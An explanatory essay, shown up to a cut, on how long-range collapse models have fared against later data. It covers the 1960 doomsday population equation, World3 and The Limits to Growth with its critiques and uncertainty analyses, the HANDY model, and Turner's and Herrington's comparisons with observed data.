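# How well long-range models of societal collapse have forecast, and what this means for forecasting AI-driven shifts in power

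## What these models claim, and how a forecast of decades can be scored

Long-range models of society are sets of equations that researchers use to explore how population, the economy, the environment or political order may change over decades. The best-known ones date from the early 1970s onwards, when computers had made it practical to calculate many linked quantities year by year. Some of their runs end in collapse. The oldest runs are now more than fifty years old, so anyone can compare them with what happened. Their record also bears on whether forecasters can say anything useful about a slow shift of economic and political power caused by artificial intelligence (AI).

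Most of these are *coupled-system models*, in which domains such as population, industry and politics affect one another over time. These effects can form feedback loops, which are chains of causes that return to their starting point and strengthen or weaken the original change. For example, more people can run more farms and workshops, whose output keeps more people alive. Many modellers use system dynamics, which combines stocks (people, factories, ore in the ground), the flows that change them (births, investment, mining) and feedback loops with delays.

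Four families of long-range models have a record long enough to examine. World3, the system dynamics model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, links population, industry, food, resources and pollution. Integrated assessment models (IAMs) link the economy, energy use and climate, and economists use them to estimate the economic cost of warming. Energy and emissions scenarios describe possible paths of fuel use and greenhouse gas emissions, which climate scientists use as inputs to physical models of the atmosphere and oceans. Structural-demographic theory traces political instability to falling living standards, rivalry among elites and weak state finances, and its proponents measure these pressures with the Political Stress Indicator (PSI). The simpler alternatives are trend extrapolation, expert judgement and statistical models of conflict.

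"Collapse" means something different in each family of models. In World3, it is a fall in population and industrial output, usually one that follows growth past a sustainable level (overshoot) and is steeper than the rise. Climate economists seldom use the word, and describe bad outcomes as losses of output or of welfare, meaning how well people live. Structural-demographic theorists mean a breakdown of political order, such as civil war, which can happen in a state while world population and output keep rising. A forecast of collapse can therefore be scored only if it specifies a quantity, the size of its fall and a date.

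### An equation with a date

An older and much simpler study had all of that except the fall. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a single curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. All three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois.

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they compete for food, and then their number levels off. Von Foerster and colleagues assumed the reverse for humans. People communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population might cope better with nature than a small one, and its growth rate might rise with its size. If the growth rate is roughly proportional to the number of people, each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, and the curve reaches infinity on a particular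 date:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. 2026.87 falls in mid-November 2026, with a margin of 5.5 years either way. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains that the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

The three chose the constants to bring the curve as close as possible to the 24 estimates. This is *calibration*, which means choosing a model's numerical settings so that its output matches known data. The typical miss was about 7 percent, which is small for rough guesses of population over two thousand years.

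A *hindcast* runs a model over past years and compares the results with what happened, for example by checking the curve's value for 1800 against population estimates for that year. Von Foerster and colleagues instead claimed that Charlemagne, given the formula and the population evidence of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They measured these errors against the date the formula gave in 1960, which no event had confirmed, so the exercise showed only that the fit was stable. They also took comfort in having to extrapolate only 4 percent beyond their last data point. That figure refers to time, and over that span their formula takes the population from three billion to infinity.

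An *out-of-sample test*, which compares a model's predictions with data not used to build or calibrate the model, could confirm or refute the curve. Every world population count since 1960 provides such a test for this equation.

### Was it a forecast at all?

A *scenario* is a model run under stated assumptions, with no claim that those assumptions will hold. A *forecast* is a dated claim about what will happen that events can prove wrong. The subtitle of the 1960 paper is worded as a scenario, in which population will approach infinity on 13 November 2026 if it keeps growing as it had for two millennia. Fifteen days later, Science News left out that condition in its headline, *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960).

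Several later readers favor the conditional reading of von Foerster's forecast. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster, who meant it as a tongue-in-cheek demonstration that a fixed model of a changing society is hopeless, and as a call to act on population growth. Korotayev and Malkov (2012), in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, take the paper's real message to be that the centuries-old pattern of growth was about to end.

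The paper makes stronger claims than its defenders do. It says that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years" and expresses "considerable confidence" that technology will go on feeding everyone for at least three more generations. It also recommends a control mechanism, called a "peoplo-stat", to hold population constant by cutting the birth rate to about half, and it mentions proposals under discussion at the time, including legislation and heavy taxes on families with more than two children. Advice of this kind needs a forecast to support it, because there is little reason to tax third children over an outcome that is merely imaginable.

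Builders of much larger models also often deny that they are predicting, while giving dates and telling governments what to do. Demographers make this disclaimer by calling their results "projections". McGill University's *Don't Panic* (2025) announced an article by Clark and colleagues, written to calm alarm over falling birth rates, under the title "Population Projection is not a Crystal Ball".

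This matters for scoring because no event can refute a pure scenario. Population growth slowed, so the scenario's condition was not met and its "if" statement was not refuted. The reading that Korotayev and Malkov prefer, that growth would leave the curve before its final date, did come true, but it could hardly have failed because no population can be infinite. Population figures alone also cannot show whether people heeded a warning or the forecast was wrong from the start. When a text attaches dates and advice to a run, the fair approach is to score that run as a forecast and then ask separately whether anyone changed course because of it. The equation is easy to score because it gives a population for every year before the final date.

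### Sixty-six years of counts

The actual figures come from FRED's *Population, Total for World*, a World Bank series that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes. The table compares them with the equation's results and with a *naive baseline*, a simple rule such as "no change" or "the trend continues" that a useful model should beat. The baseline here starts with the 1960 population of 3.02 billion and grows at a constant 1.48 percent a year, the rate the equation gives for 1960. Populations are in billions, and the actual growth rate shown for each year is that of the following year.

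| Year | Equation | Actual | Equation's error | Naive baseline | Growth rate, equation | Growth rate, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.59 | 4.06 | −12% | 3.77 | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.30 | −5% | 4.70 | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.16 | +12% | 5.44 | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.85 | +238% | 7.30 | 14.4% | 0.8% |

For forty years the equation was never far off, but then it was wrong by a factor of more than three. It gives an infinite population for November 13, 2026, when about 8.3 billion people were alive, according to the United Nations figure quoted in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). The stated margin of error does not explain the discrepancy. Moving doomsday to 2032, the latest date within the margin, and leaving the other constants unchanged still gives nearly 15 billion people for 2020. The margin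 measured how precisely the 24 estimates determined the constants, but did not include the chance that the curve would stop applying.

The baseline does better in 1975, worse in 1990, about equally well in 2000 and much better in 2020, when it is 7 percent too low. Some of its success is luck in the starting year. Someone who started in 1970 and held that year's growth rate of about 2.1 percent would have forecast 10.4 billion people for 2020, which is a third too many but still much closer than 26.6 billion.

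Commentators disagree about when the equation stopped being accurate. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its accuracy began to falter around 1993. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) puts the visible divergence in the late 1970s, and Korotayev and Malkov put its start only a few years after the equation was published. Much of the disagreement disappears when population levels and growth rates are considered separately. Actual growth fell below the equation's rate in about 1975 and never caught up, but the population stayed above the curve for another two decades because the curve had started too low. Willms noted in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the real population was still above the curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. The curve overtook it within the following year.

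The forecast was close to the actual total in 1990 because it had been too low and was rising too fast, so it had to cross the actual figure before becoming too high. Anyone who checked only the 1990 total would have found an error of 5 percent and thought the forecast was good, even though its growth rate was already wrong by more than half.

### Rival curves, and a reason for the curve

A good fit is also weak evidence for a model when other models fit equally well. A *discriminating test* is a comparison in which rival models or scenarios predict visibly different results. Such a test could use two curves that Korotayev and Malkov fitted to world population from the year 1 to 1973. One is a simple hyperbola, which is the 1960 equation with the exponent rounded to 1, and the other squares the number of years left before the curve reaches infinity. Both account for more than 99.6 percent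 of the variation in the data, but the simple curve reaches infinity in 2014 and the squared one in 2065.

For 1973, the simple and squared curves give populations of 3.98 and 3.96 billion, too close for a count that year to tell them apart. For 2000, they give 11.7 and 7.9 billion, which is enough of a difference to test them. The squared curve, which fit the past slightly less well, came closer to the true 6.2 billion, but both forecasts failed. The simple curve also did far worse for 2000 than the original equation, even though it was fitted to data that ran fifteen years later. Those extra years included the fastest population growth ever recorded, and the curve projected that growth forward. The same method also fits world economic output over the same centuries almost perfectly, and it predicts infinite output on 23 July 2005.

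One might hope that a model with real causes inside it would be safer than a bare curve. The economist Michael Kremer built one, whose basic version Korotayev and Malkov set out step by step. Technology limits how many people the world can support, so population grows in proportion to technology. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people. Put the two together and the growth rate of population is proportional to population:

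dN/dt = N² / C

where C is a constant. Ten times as many people means ten times as many inventors improving a technology that is already about ten times as productive, so the yearly increase is a hundred times larger. This is a coupled-system model in miniature, and as an explanation of the past it is much better than a remark about coalitions. It is also the same curve, with the same infinity at the end. Coupling the two domains supplied a reason for the trend and gave no warning of the turn.

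### Why fertility broke it

The 1960 equation combines births and deaths into one number that rises with population. The idea held up fairly well for deaths. Life expectancy rose from 48 years in 1960 to 74 in 2026, according to the table in StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World*, and DeGeurin says von Foerster was right that ingenuity would keep the world mostly fed. But the average number of children per woman fell from 5.07 in 1965 to 4.08 in 1975, 2.75 in 2000 and 2.23 in 2026. In Gibbs's article, Cohen says von Foerster did not allow for people choosing smaller families. Total population responds slowly to that change because the large generations already born go on to have children, which is why the equation's population forecasts looked accurate for so long after the growth rate had begun to fall.

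In 1960, von Foerster and colleagues identified the one change that would break their curve, a fall in family size, but they thought it extraordinarily difficult to bring about and left it out of their equation. Their "peoplo-stat" was supposed to bring families down to "just a little above two children". Families are now about that size, and the global birth rate is roughly half what it was then, as Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*.

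It is not clear that modellers in 1960 could have included the decline in fertility. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), think humanity is probably already below replacement fertility, the level at which each generation just replaces itself. They find that none of the usual explanations accounts for the pattern of decline across 236 countries. If the cause is still disputed after sixty years of data, modellers in 1960 had little basis for calibrating a model of it.

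Fitting a curve to a slowdown that has already happened is much easier than forecasting one. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the hyperbola with data up to 2023 and found that it held only from about 1700 to 2000. He then added a term that bends the curve over before it reaches infinity. The new version matches the slowdown because he designed it to, but it also forecasts that population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030. The World Bank series he used stood at 8.22 billion in 2025 and was rising by about 75 million a year. Unless growth stops almost immediately, population will pass the forecast peak several years before 2030.

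Larger models won't necessarily fail in the same way, but these failures suggest three questions to ask about them. Did the builders make a dated claim in advance, or did they fit the curve once the turn was visible? Did the claim beat a naive baseline, such as a straight line extended from past data? Would a rival model that predicted a quite different future have passed the same test?

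## How World3 produces collapse

Unlike the 1960 doomsday equation, the world models of the 1970s included mechanisms that could reverse growth, largely because their inventor, Jay Forrester, came from control engineering. That field studies how machines correct their own errors and what goes wrong when the correction comes late. Forrester worked on automatic controls and early computers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) before moving to its management school in 1956. There he explained waves of hiring and layoffs as a form of overshoot, in which managers reacted too late or too strongly to changes in sales. He named the method system dynamics and extended it from companies to cities.

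In 1970 Forrester attended a meeting of the Club of Rome, an informal group of industrialists, scientists and officials worried about global problems. According to American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012), he sketched a model of the world on the flight home and had a version running within weeks. He published this model, World2, in *World Dynamics* in 1971. Its diagram, reproduced in Strategic Modelling and Business Dynamics' *Appendix*, links population, capital investment, natural resources, pollution and agriculture. Forrester's former student Dennis Meadows then led the team that built World3 for the Club, and *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) presented the results to the public. The book sold 10 million copies. New editions followed in 1992 and 2004, with only small changes to the model.

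### Stocks, flows and four hundred numbers

World3 has five sectors, which match the five parts of World2. Of its roughly 150 equations, 12 describe stocks and 21 describe flows. These must follow simple bookkeeping rules, such as that population can change only through births and deaths. The other equations, more than a hundred, carry information between sectors and can take almost any form. They determine, for example, how much a food shortage shortens lives. The model also contains more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values.

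The form of World3's equations can matter as much as the numbers in them. The model calculates life expectancy by multiplying a normal lifespan by separate factors for food, health services, pollution and crowding, so good health services cannot make up for a lack of food. WorldDynamics, a later version of the software whose developers list every equation, includes the table for food. In that table, doubling food per person from the subsistence level raises life expectancy by 20 percent, while halving food from that level cuts life expectancy in half.

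All the stocks follow the same rule:

stock next year = stock this year + (yearly inflow − yearly outflow)

For industrial capital, meaning factories and machines, the inflow is reinvestment and the outflow is wear. Leaving out a correction for idle capacity, World3 calculates them like this:

output = capital × (1 − share used for extraction) / capital needed per unit of output

reinvestment = output × (1 − shares going to food, services and consumption)

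wear = capital / average lifetime of capital

Suppose there are 300 units of capital, every three units outside extraction yield one unit of output a year, and capital lasts 15 years. People consume 40 percent of output, food production takes 10 percent and services take 20 percent, which leaves 30 percent to reinvest. These are round numbers for illustration. The share of capital that extraction takes comes from the model's own table, and is 5 percent while at least 60 percent of the original resources remain and 50 percent when only 30 percent remain.

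| Resources left | Year | Capital at start | Used for extraction | Output | Reinvested | Worn out | Capital at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% or more | 1 | 300 | 15 | 95 | 28.5 | 20 | 308.5 |
| 60% or more | 2 | 308.5 | 15.4 | 97.7 | 29.3 | 20.6 | 317.2 |
| 30% | 1 | 300 | 150 | 50 | 15 | 20 | 295 |
| 30% | 2 | 295 | 147.5 | 49.2 | 14.8 | 19.7 | 290.1 |

Only the resource stock differs between the two cases, yet capital grows by nearly 3 percent a year in the first and shrinks by nearly 2 percent in the second. With these numbers, growth ends when extraction takes a third of all capital, which happens when about 36 percent of resources are left. World3 repeats this kind of calculation for every stock from 1900 to 2100.

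### The standard run

The team's best-known run, the "standard run", has no major change in human values or in how the world economy had worked since 1900. Capital and population both grow exponentially, because more capital produces more output to reinvest and more people have more children. The modellers put the 1970 resource stock at 250 years' supply at that year's rate of use. But use rises with population and wealth, and they expected the rest of the world to follow the United States, where the average person used about seven times the world average. If use grows by 4 percent a year, a 250-year supply lasts about 60 years.

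As the best ores run out, extraction takes more of the capital and total output falls, leaving less for hospitals, fertilizer and new machines. When food per person drops to half of what people want, World3 raises farming's share of output from 10 to 20 percent. Industry can reinvest only what remains after these other uses, so reinvestment shrinks. Once it no longer replaces the capital that wears out, the industrial base contracts, and so does farming, which by then depends on industrial supplies.

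Population keeps rising for a while, because there are many young adults and family-size habits take a generation or two to change. Then lack of food and health care pushes up the death rate. *A Synopsis*, by Meadows, Randers and Meadows, summarises the 2004 edition, in which population passes seven billion and starts to fall around 2030.

*Validity and robustness of system dynamics global models* (Du Plessix, 2021) supports this account of the model. It measured how strongly each feedback loop influenced World3's behaviour. In the part of the model covering capital and resources, the reinvestment loop drove the growth, and resource scarcity caused the decline by cutting investment.

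Showing that the world works this way is harder. Meadows and colleagues reported that the standard run generally agreed with history from 1900 to 1970. But about 95 percent of the model's resources remained in 1970, and its extraction costs do not begin to rise until 40 percent have been used. The mechanism that ends growth had no effect during those seventy years, so a good match with history could not test it.

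### Twice the resources

The team knew that the resource estimate might be too low, so they ran World3 again with twice the stock. If use grows by 4 percent a year, a stock that would last 500 years at a constant rate of use lasts about 76 years, only 16 years longer than a stock half the size. The 2004 edition has a similar run that also assumes better extraction technology. In that run, industry grows for about 20 years longer than it does without these changes.

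Industry grows much larger in those extra years, until pollution stops its growth. World3 calculates industrial pollution from the same use of materials per person that depletes resources. Pollution takes effect after a delay, so when damage first appears, more pollution has already been released that has yet to take effect. Pollution also slows the environment's ability to clean itself, which takes twice as long at about 26 times the 1970 pollution level. Farmland is damaged at lower levels. Soil loses 10 percent of its fertility a year at ten times the 1970 level and 30 percent at twenty times, not counting any recovery. Food production falls and the death rate jumps.

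These links are among the weakest in the model. Meadows and colleagues described the effect of pollution on human lifespan as almost totally unknown. They drew several possible curves, found that the choice made little difference to the model's general behaviour, and used what they considered a cautious guess. The run that allows for an error in the resource estimate therefore depends on guesses about pollution instead.

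*The Limits to Growth* then removed one obstacle to growth after another in the model. In one run, recycling cut the need for new raw materials by three quarters from 1975 onward, but pollution then ended growth. When pollution per unit of output was also cut by three quarters, the world ran short of farmland and then of food. When crop yields were doubled as well, industry grew so large that pollution became the problem again.

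But each of these improvements happens only once, while growth continues every year. A fourfold cut in pollution per unit of output offsets only 35 years of growth at 4 percent. Exponential growth eventually overtakes any one-off improvement, and showing this doesn't require the model's 150 equations. A technology that kept improving as fast as industry grew would change the result.

### Finding or assumption?

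Meadows and colleagues said their work was prediction "only in the most limited sense of the word". They compared it to saying that a thrown ball will rise, slow down and fall, which anyone can do without knowing how high it will go. They argued that a system's feedback loops similarly determine whether it grows, oscillates or collapses, while the exact numbers mostly affect the timing. Yet they also wrote that, without major change, population and industrial growth "will certainly stop" within a century. The comparison also holds only if the feedback loops are as well established as gravity, and in 1972 critics disputed the model's account of how an industrial economy responds to scarcity.

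The 2004 synopsis lists three causes of overshoot: rapid growth, a limit, and a delay or mistake in responding to it. The standard run contains all three, so its overshoot is unsurprising. The fall is severe in large part because the modellers chose not to include a separate stock of renewable resources such as wind or solar power. *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model* (Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros, 2019) argues that this omission nearly guarantees a collapse. The same equations produce quite different behaviour if families have only two children and investment only replaces worn-out capital. Collapse therefore follows from the equations combined with the assumption that people keep pursuing growth until something physical stops them.

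World3's equations also contain no prices. When copper becomes scarce in a market, its price rises, so buyers use less, recyclers recover more and mining companies look for new deposits. In World3, resource use per person depends on industrial output per person, so at a given level of wealth people use as much when the mines are nearly empty as when they were full. Scarcity raises the cost of extraction but doesn't directly reduce demand.

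Meadows and colleagues replied that markets are implicit in the model, because capital moves between competing needs almost without delay. They also pointed out that new technology costs capital and takes time. In one of their 2004 runs, better pollution control, higher yields and soil protection together delayed the collapse until after 2070, when the technology became too expensive. Adding more efficient use of resources turned the collapse into a gradual decline. That run ends the century with just under eight billion people, living about as well as people did in 2000. The large difference from the standard run comes from assumptions about how fast technology improves and what it costs.

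*Models of Doom* (1973), by a group at the University of Sussex, also focused on technology. American Scientist considers it the most carefully argued rebuttal. The book argued that adding continuing technical progress to the sectors that lacked it would postpone the catastrophe indefinitely. The modellers' point about cost is a fair answer to anyone who treats progress as free, but the shape of the curve also depends on how fast progress will be, which their point does not settle.

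### Measurement without data

The economist William Nordhaus attacked World2 in a 1973 paper subtitled "Measurement Without Data". He complained that none of the model's relationships came from actual data or empirical studies, and that Forrester was content if his assumptions seemed plausible to Forrester himself. Nordhaus also thought that forecasting 130 years ahead showed a lack of humility, and he singled out the prediction that the world's material standard of living would peak in 1990. Another economist, Steve Keen, quotes the paper's main passages in an article that turns them against Nordhaus's own later work on climate. Chuck Willer submitted Keen's article to the Oregon legislature (Willer 2023, *Testimony of Chuck Willer*).

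That last prediction failed, because world output per person was still rising decades later. The charge about data applies to World2 but only partly to World3. The World3 team plotted steel consumption against income for many countries and used family-planning surveys from seventeen countries to estimate how many children people wanted. They had no such evidence for the effect of pollution on lifespan, and American Scientist criticises them for giving no statistical analysis of their errors.

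Forrester and the World3 team defended their models as vehemently as their critics attacked them. In a later paper on testing, quoted by American Scientist, Forrester and a student wrote that the ultimate aim of validation is confidence in a model's usefulness for policy. This does not really answer Nordhaus, because a model is useful for policy only if it is right about what the policies would do, and checking that takes data. The World3 team argued more convincingly that politicians already rely on models in their heads, and that a written model at least lets other people find the mistakes.

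### Ten percent changes and a million runs

In 1976 Vermeulen and de Jongh changed three of World3's settings by 10 percent each from 1975 onward, and the population collapse disappeared. According to Heath and colleagues, the settings that most affected the results included the capital needed per unit of output, the lifetime of capital and the share of output that people consume.

In the example with 300 units of capital, capital grows by 8.5 units in the first year, while resources are plentiful. It grows by only 0.2 units if each unit of output takes 10 percent more capital, consumption rises by 10 percent, and machines wear out 10 percent sooner. If all three changes are reversed, it grows by 17.7 units. Growth is the difference between two larger flows, reinvestment and wear, so modest changes to both can erase or double it. This contradicts the claim that the numbers affect only the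 timing.

A critic quoted by EncycloReader lists three structural assumptions that are doubtful and to which the model's results are sensitive: capital and output keep a fixed ratio, reinvestment gets only the output left over from other uses, and labour plays a weak role. The second matters a great deal in the example. When extraction takes half of all capital, only 30 percent of output goes to reinvestment, so the industrial base shrinks. It would stop shrinking if people consumed less and reinvested 40 percent. Societies have made sacrifices of this kind in wartime, but the standard run does not include that option.

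The dispute resumed in 2012, when Castro argued in the journal GAIA that it was premature to claim from simulation models that a collapse was imminent. Graham Turner, who had compared World3 with historical data and found a close match, replied that the model was more than a mathematical exercise. He added that nobody had yet done a full uncertainty analysis. Gaya Herrington later also compared the model with data.

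Heath and colleagues supplied the missing analysis in 2019. They rewrote World3 in a modern programming language, checked that it reproduced the standard run, and ran it a million times with randomly varied settings. This method, called Monte Carlo analysis, shows how uncertainty in a model's inputs affects its results. They calculated how much to vary each setting where the original data allowed. Otherwise they chose a figure, typically a standard deviation of 15 to 20 percent for a setting based on intuition or a single source.

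Results varied widely between runs. The standard deviation of population reached about 1.5 billion people, or 0.43 times the 1970 population. For industrial output per person it reached 0.54 times the 1970 value, and for pollution 3.6 times. In 2030, population across the middle 90 percent of runs covered a range of 3.76 billion people. Yet more than 95 percent of the runs had nearly the same shape as the standard run. A few avoided any sharp fall without a change of policy.

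The overall shape persists even though the numbers vary, which seems to vindicate the modellers. But this is also compatible with the 1976 result, because Heath and colleagues varied each setting independently. If three settings each have a standard deviation of 10 percent, the chance that all three are off by at least that much, each in the direction needed to prevent collapse, is about 1 in 250. A random search will therefore seldom find that combination. A society facing shortages, however, does not choose its consumption and investment at random, and might change several things at once for the same reason.

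The million runs also all used the same equations, which include no renewable resources or prices. The runs show that collapse is a stable result of that structure, but they cannot test whether the structure is right. Heath and colleagues themselves warn that errors in the structure could be larger than errors in the settings.

### Collapse in four equations

Much smaller models can produce the same rise and fall. In 2014 Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay published HANDY (Human and Nature Dynamics), which divides society into elites and commoners. The modelled society can collapse either because people exhaust nature or because the elites take so much that the commoners starve. The model's political overtones drew heavy criticism, and NASA, whose research tools the study had used, had a disclaimer added saying the work was independent.

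Grammaticos, Willox and Satsuma (2019), in *Revisiting the Human and Nature Dynamics model*, removed the social classes and still found collapse, along with two other outcomes: a steady state and an endless cycle of plenty and scarcity. Badoual, Grammaticos and colleagues (2026), in *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects*, then added a stock that cannot renew itself. Leaving out a small technical term, their model is:

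dx/dt = A(r) x

dy/dt = y (C − y) − h x y / (x + y)

dz/dt = h x y / (x + y) + g x w / (x + w) − B(r) x

dw/dt = −g̃ x w / (x + w)

Here x is population, y is renewable resources, z is stored reserves and w is non-renewable resources. Reserves per person, r = z/x, determine population growth, A, and consumption per person, B. C is the most that nature can hold. h sets how fast people extract renewable resources, and g and g̃ do the same for non-renewable ones. g is smaller than g̃ if some of what people extract is wasted.

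When nature is abundant, each person can extract at most h. If everyone consumes more than that, renewable resources cannot support any population, however small, and people survive only while the other stocks last. With h set to 1, consumption of 1.5 per person leads to collapse. Consumption of 1.05 also does, but so slowly that the decline could be mistaken for stability. At 0.6, the population stabilizes and nature settles at 60 percent of its capacity. When consumption exceeds h, a larger non-renewable stock raises the population's peak and delays its collapse but does not prevent it.

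Keeping consumption below h does not guarantee survival. In one run that met the conditions for a steady state, the population still used up its reserves and died out. Cutting extraction partway through the run only delayed the extinction. Cutting both extraction and consumption saved the population, but the same cuts made slightly later would have failed.

Badoual and colleagues prefer this approach to models with hundreds of poorly known settings, whose long-term predictions they do not trust. A small model lets readers see exactly which assumption leads to collapse. But time in these equations does not correspond to calendar dates, and the researchers make no forecast for the real world, so census or mining statistics cannot show the model to be wrong.

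The oldest model of this type was applied to a real society. In 1998 Brander and Taylor used just two variables, population and a renewable resource, to explain how the people of Easter Island had supposedly prospered, overused their land and then died off in large numbers in the 1600s. The mechanism is simple and plausible, and the equations readily produce such a crash. But recent studies, including work on ancient genomes and on the island's farmland, have shown that the crash did not happen, as Badoual and colleagues acknowledge.

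## World3 against fifty years of data

Forrester's World2 projected that material living standards would peak in 1990, one of the earliest dated claims in this family of models and one that Nordhaus singled out in his attack on World2. The figure captions in Reason's *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* attribute the slowdown in the model's basic run to falling natural resources, which hold back industry and population. No such peak occurred. In World Bank figures adjusted for inflation, world output per person was more than 50 percent higher in the early 2020s than in 1990. Someone in 1971 who assumed that living standards would keep rising would have made a better forecast.

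Forrester had not built the model to get dates right. In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, Forrester (1971) described such models as "not derived statistically from time-series data". They represented a system's structure, based on what people inside the system already knew. He thought people had enough data and lacked only the ability to work out its consequences. Building a model this way may be good for discovering how a company's own policies cause its troubles, but it provides no record of past errors from which to judge how far off a date might be.

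### What the 1972 book did not predict

In every scenario in *The Limits to Growth*, the world economy is still growing in 2000, yet critics often wrongly say the book forecast that resources would run out by 1990 or that the world would collapse by 2000. Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, found an early version of this charge in a 1972 New York Times review by three economists, who quoted the book as saying that reserves of vital materials would run out within 40 years. The book had attributed that statement to the US Bureau of Mines. Later critics picked the shortest lifetimes from the book's table of reserves and ignored a column that allowed for larger reserves. By 2002 even the United Nations Environment Programme was repeating the claim that the book had predicted collapse by 2000.

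People also cite a bet that the ecologist Paul Ehrlich lost to the economist Julian Simon. Ehrlich had bet that the price of five commodities would rise between 1980 and 1990. *Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst, 2020) points out that nobody on the World3 team made the bet, that World3 doesn't model individual commodities, and that Ehrlich would have won in a different decade.

### Turner's thirty years

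Graham Turner, of the Australian research agency CSIRO, compared the book's scenarios with data from 1970 to 2000. The World3 team had calibrated the model on data up to 1970, so the comparison was an out-of-sample test.

He used three scenarios from the book, the first of which was the standard run. The second, "comprehensive technology", assumes practically unlimited resources, worldwide birth control, and improvements in recycling, pollution control and crop yields. Together these delay the collapse until late in this century. The third, "stabilized world", also assumes two-child families and a shift from material goods to services, and it avoids collapse.

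Some of the eight variables World3 outputs have no direct equivalent in official statistics. For pollution, Turner used the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide since 1900. For services, which in World3 means health and education, he used electricity use and literacy. For resources, he used high and low estimates of the world's original energy stock, minus what people had consumed. He scaled most series to match the model's values in 1970, so he tested changes since then, not starting levels.

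Turner measured the gap between model and data in three ways. He compared their levels in 2000, allowing a difference of 20 percent, and their rates of change, allowing 50 percent. He also calculated the normalised root mean square deviation (NRMSD), the typical gap over the whole period divided by the average of the data.

The standard run clearly fit the data best. In 2000 it was within about 5 percent of the observed value for food per person and about 15 percent for industrial output per person and pollution. Its normalized root mean square deviation was below 20 percent for every variable except the death rate. The technology run overestimated services by 35 percent when measured by electricity use and by 80 percent when measured by literacy. The stabilized run underestimated population by about 25 percent, and both alternatives put pollution at less than half the observed level.

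But the standard run was compared only with two scenarios that were bound to diverge from the data, because they assume sweeping changes in technology and behaviour that nobody made. Turner acknowledged that he was testing the scenarios as much as the model. A harder test would have compared the standard run with a different model that also assumed no such changes but did not end in collapse.

Turner thought the match partly validated World3. He argued that a serious flaw in one sector would spread through the connected equations and cause visible errors elsewhere. But his own population figures show that errors can cancel out instead. Actual birth and death rates were both lower than in the standard run, yet the run's total population was nearly right.

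The larger difficulty is that the causes of collapse had barely begun to operate by 2000. Between 76 and 91 percent of energy resources remained, depending on the estimate, and extraction costs in World3 are still low at those levels. Pollution was two to three times its 1970 level, but in the model it reduces life expectancy by 10 percent only at forty times the 1970 level. On the low resource estimate, Turner expected extraction costs to rise noticeably around 2030. He wrote that fully confirming the model would require either the collapse itself or good independent evidence for its thresholds. His comparison therefore supports World3's account of growth but provides little evidence about how growth ends.

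In his 2012 and 2014 updates, the standard run again matched the data best. By Branderhorst's tally of the 2014 results, the standard run was the closest fit for six variables, the technology run for three, and the stabilized run for one. Two variables matched no scenario, and ties counted for every scenario involved.

### Herrington's ten variables

Gaya Herrington repeated the exercise in *Update to limits to growth* (2021), using newer data and the 2004 version of World3. The article grew out of her 2020 thesis, which she wrote under the name Branderhorst. She had expected the standard run to fit best again, but it did not.

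She compared Turner's eight variables and two more, human welfare and the ecological footprint, which estimates how much productive land and sea people's consumption requires. She also added a fourth scenario, the run with twice the resources, in which pollution causes the collapse. In the 2004 version, the technology run ends in a moderate decline because technology becomes too expensive, so only two of her four scenarios end in collapse.

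Herrington kept Turner's tolerances of 20 percent for levels and NRMSD, and 50 percent for rates of change. A scenario got a point for a variable if it came closest and at least one data series was within tolerance on both measures. When scenarios tied, each got a point. The technology run scored 7 points, the double-resources run 6, the standard run 4 and the stabilized run 3. Two variables matched no scenario.

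The table shows the errors the article reports for six of the variables. The first number in each cell is the percentage error in the level at the end of the data, and the second is the error in the rate of change over the last five years.

| Variable | Standard run | Double resources | Technology | Stabilized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | −6 / −42 | −5 / −28 | −5 / −25 | −11 / −52 |
| Birth rate | −17 / 55 | −10 / −4 | −10 / −3 | −22 / −61 |
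| Death rate | 15 / −12 | 8 / −6 | 6 / −7 | 11 / −9 |
| Food per person | −15 / −342 | −14 / −279 | −12 / −193 | −10 / −275 |
| Human welfare | −4 / −152 | −2 / −62 | −1 / −40 | −1 / −67 |
| Ecological footprint | 15 / 593 | 19 / 940 | 18 / 841 | 13 / 247 |

The model's levels look close to the data. Outside this table, the main exception was pollution measured by carbon dioxide, which was about 64 percent too high in most of the scenarios. But matching levels was fairly easy, because the World3 team had last recalibrated the model with data up to about 1990, and a quantity that changes slowly cannot drift very far from the model in 25 years. Herrington also scaled series in other units to the model's value for 1990, except for welfare and the footprint, which she scaled to later values.

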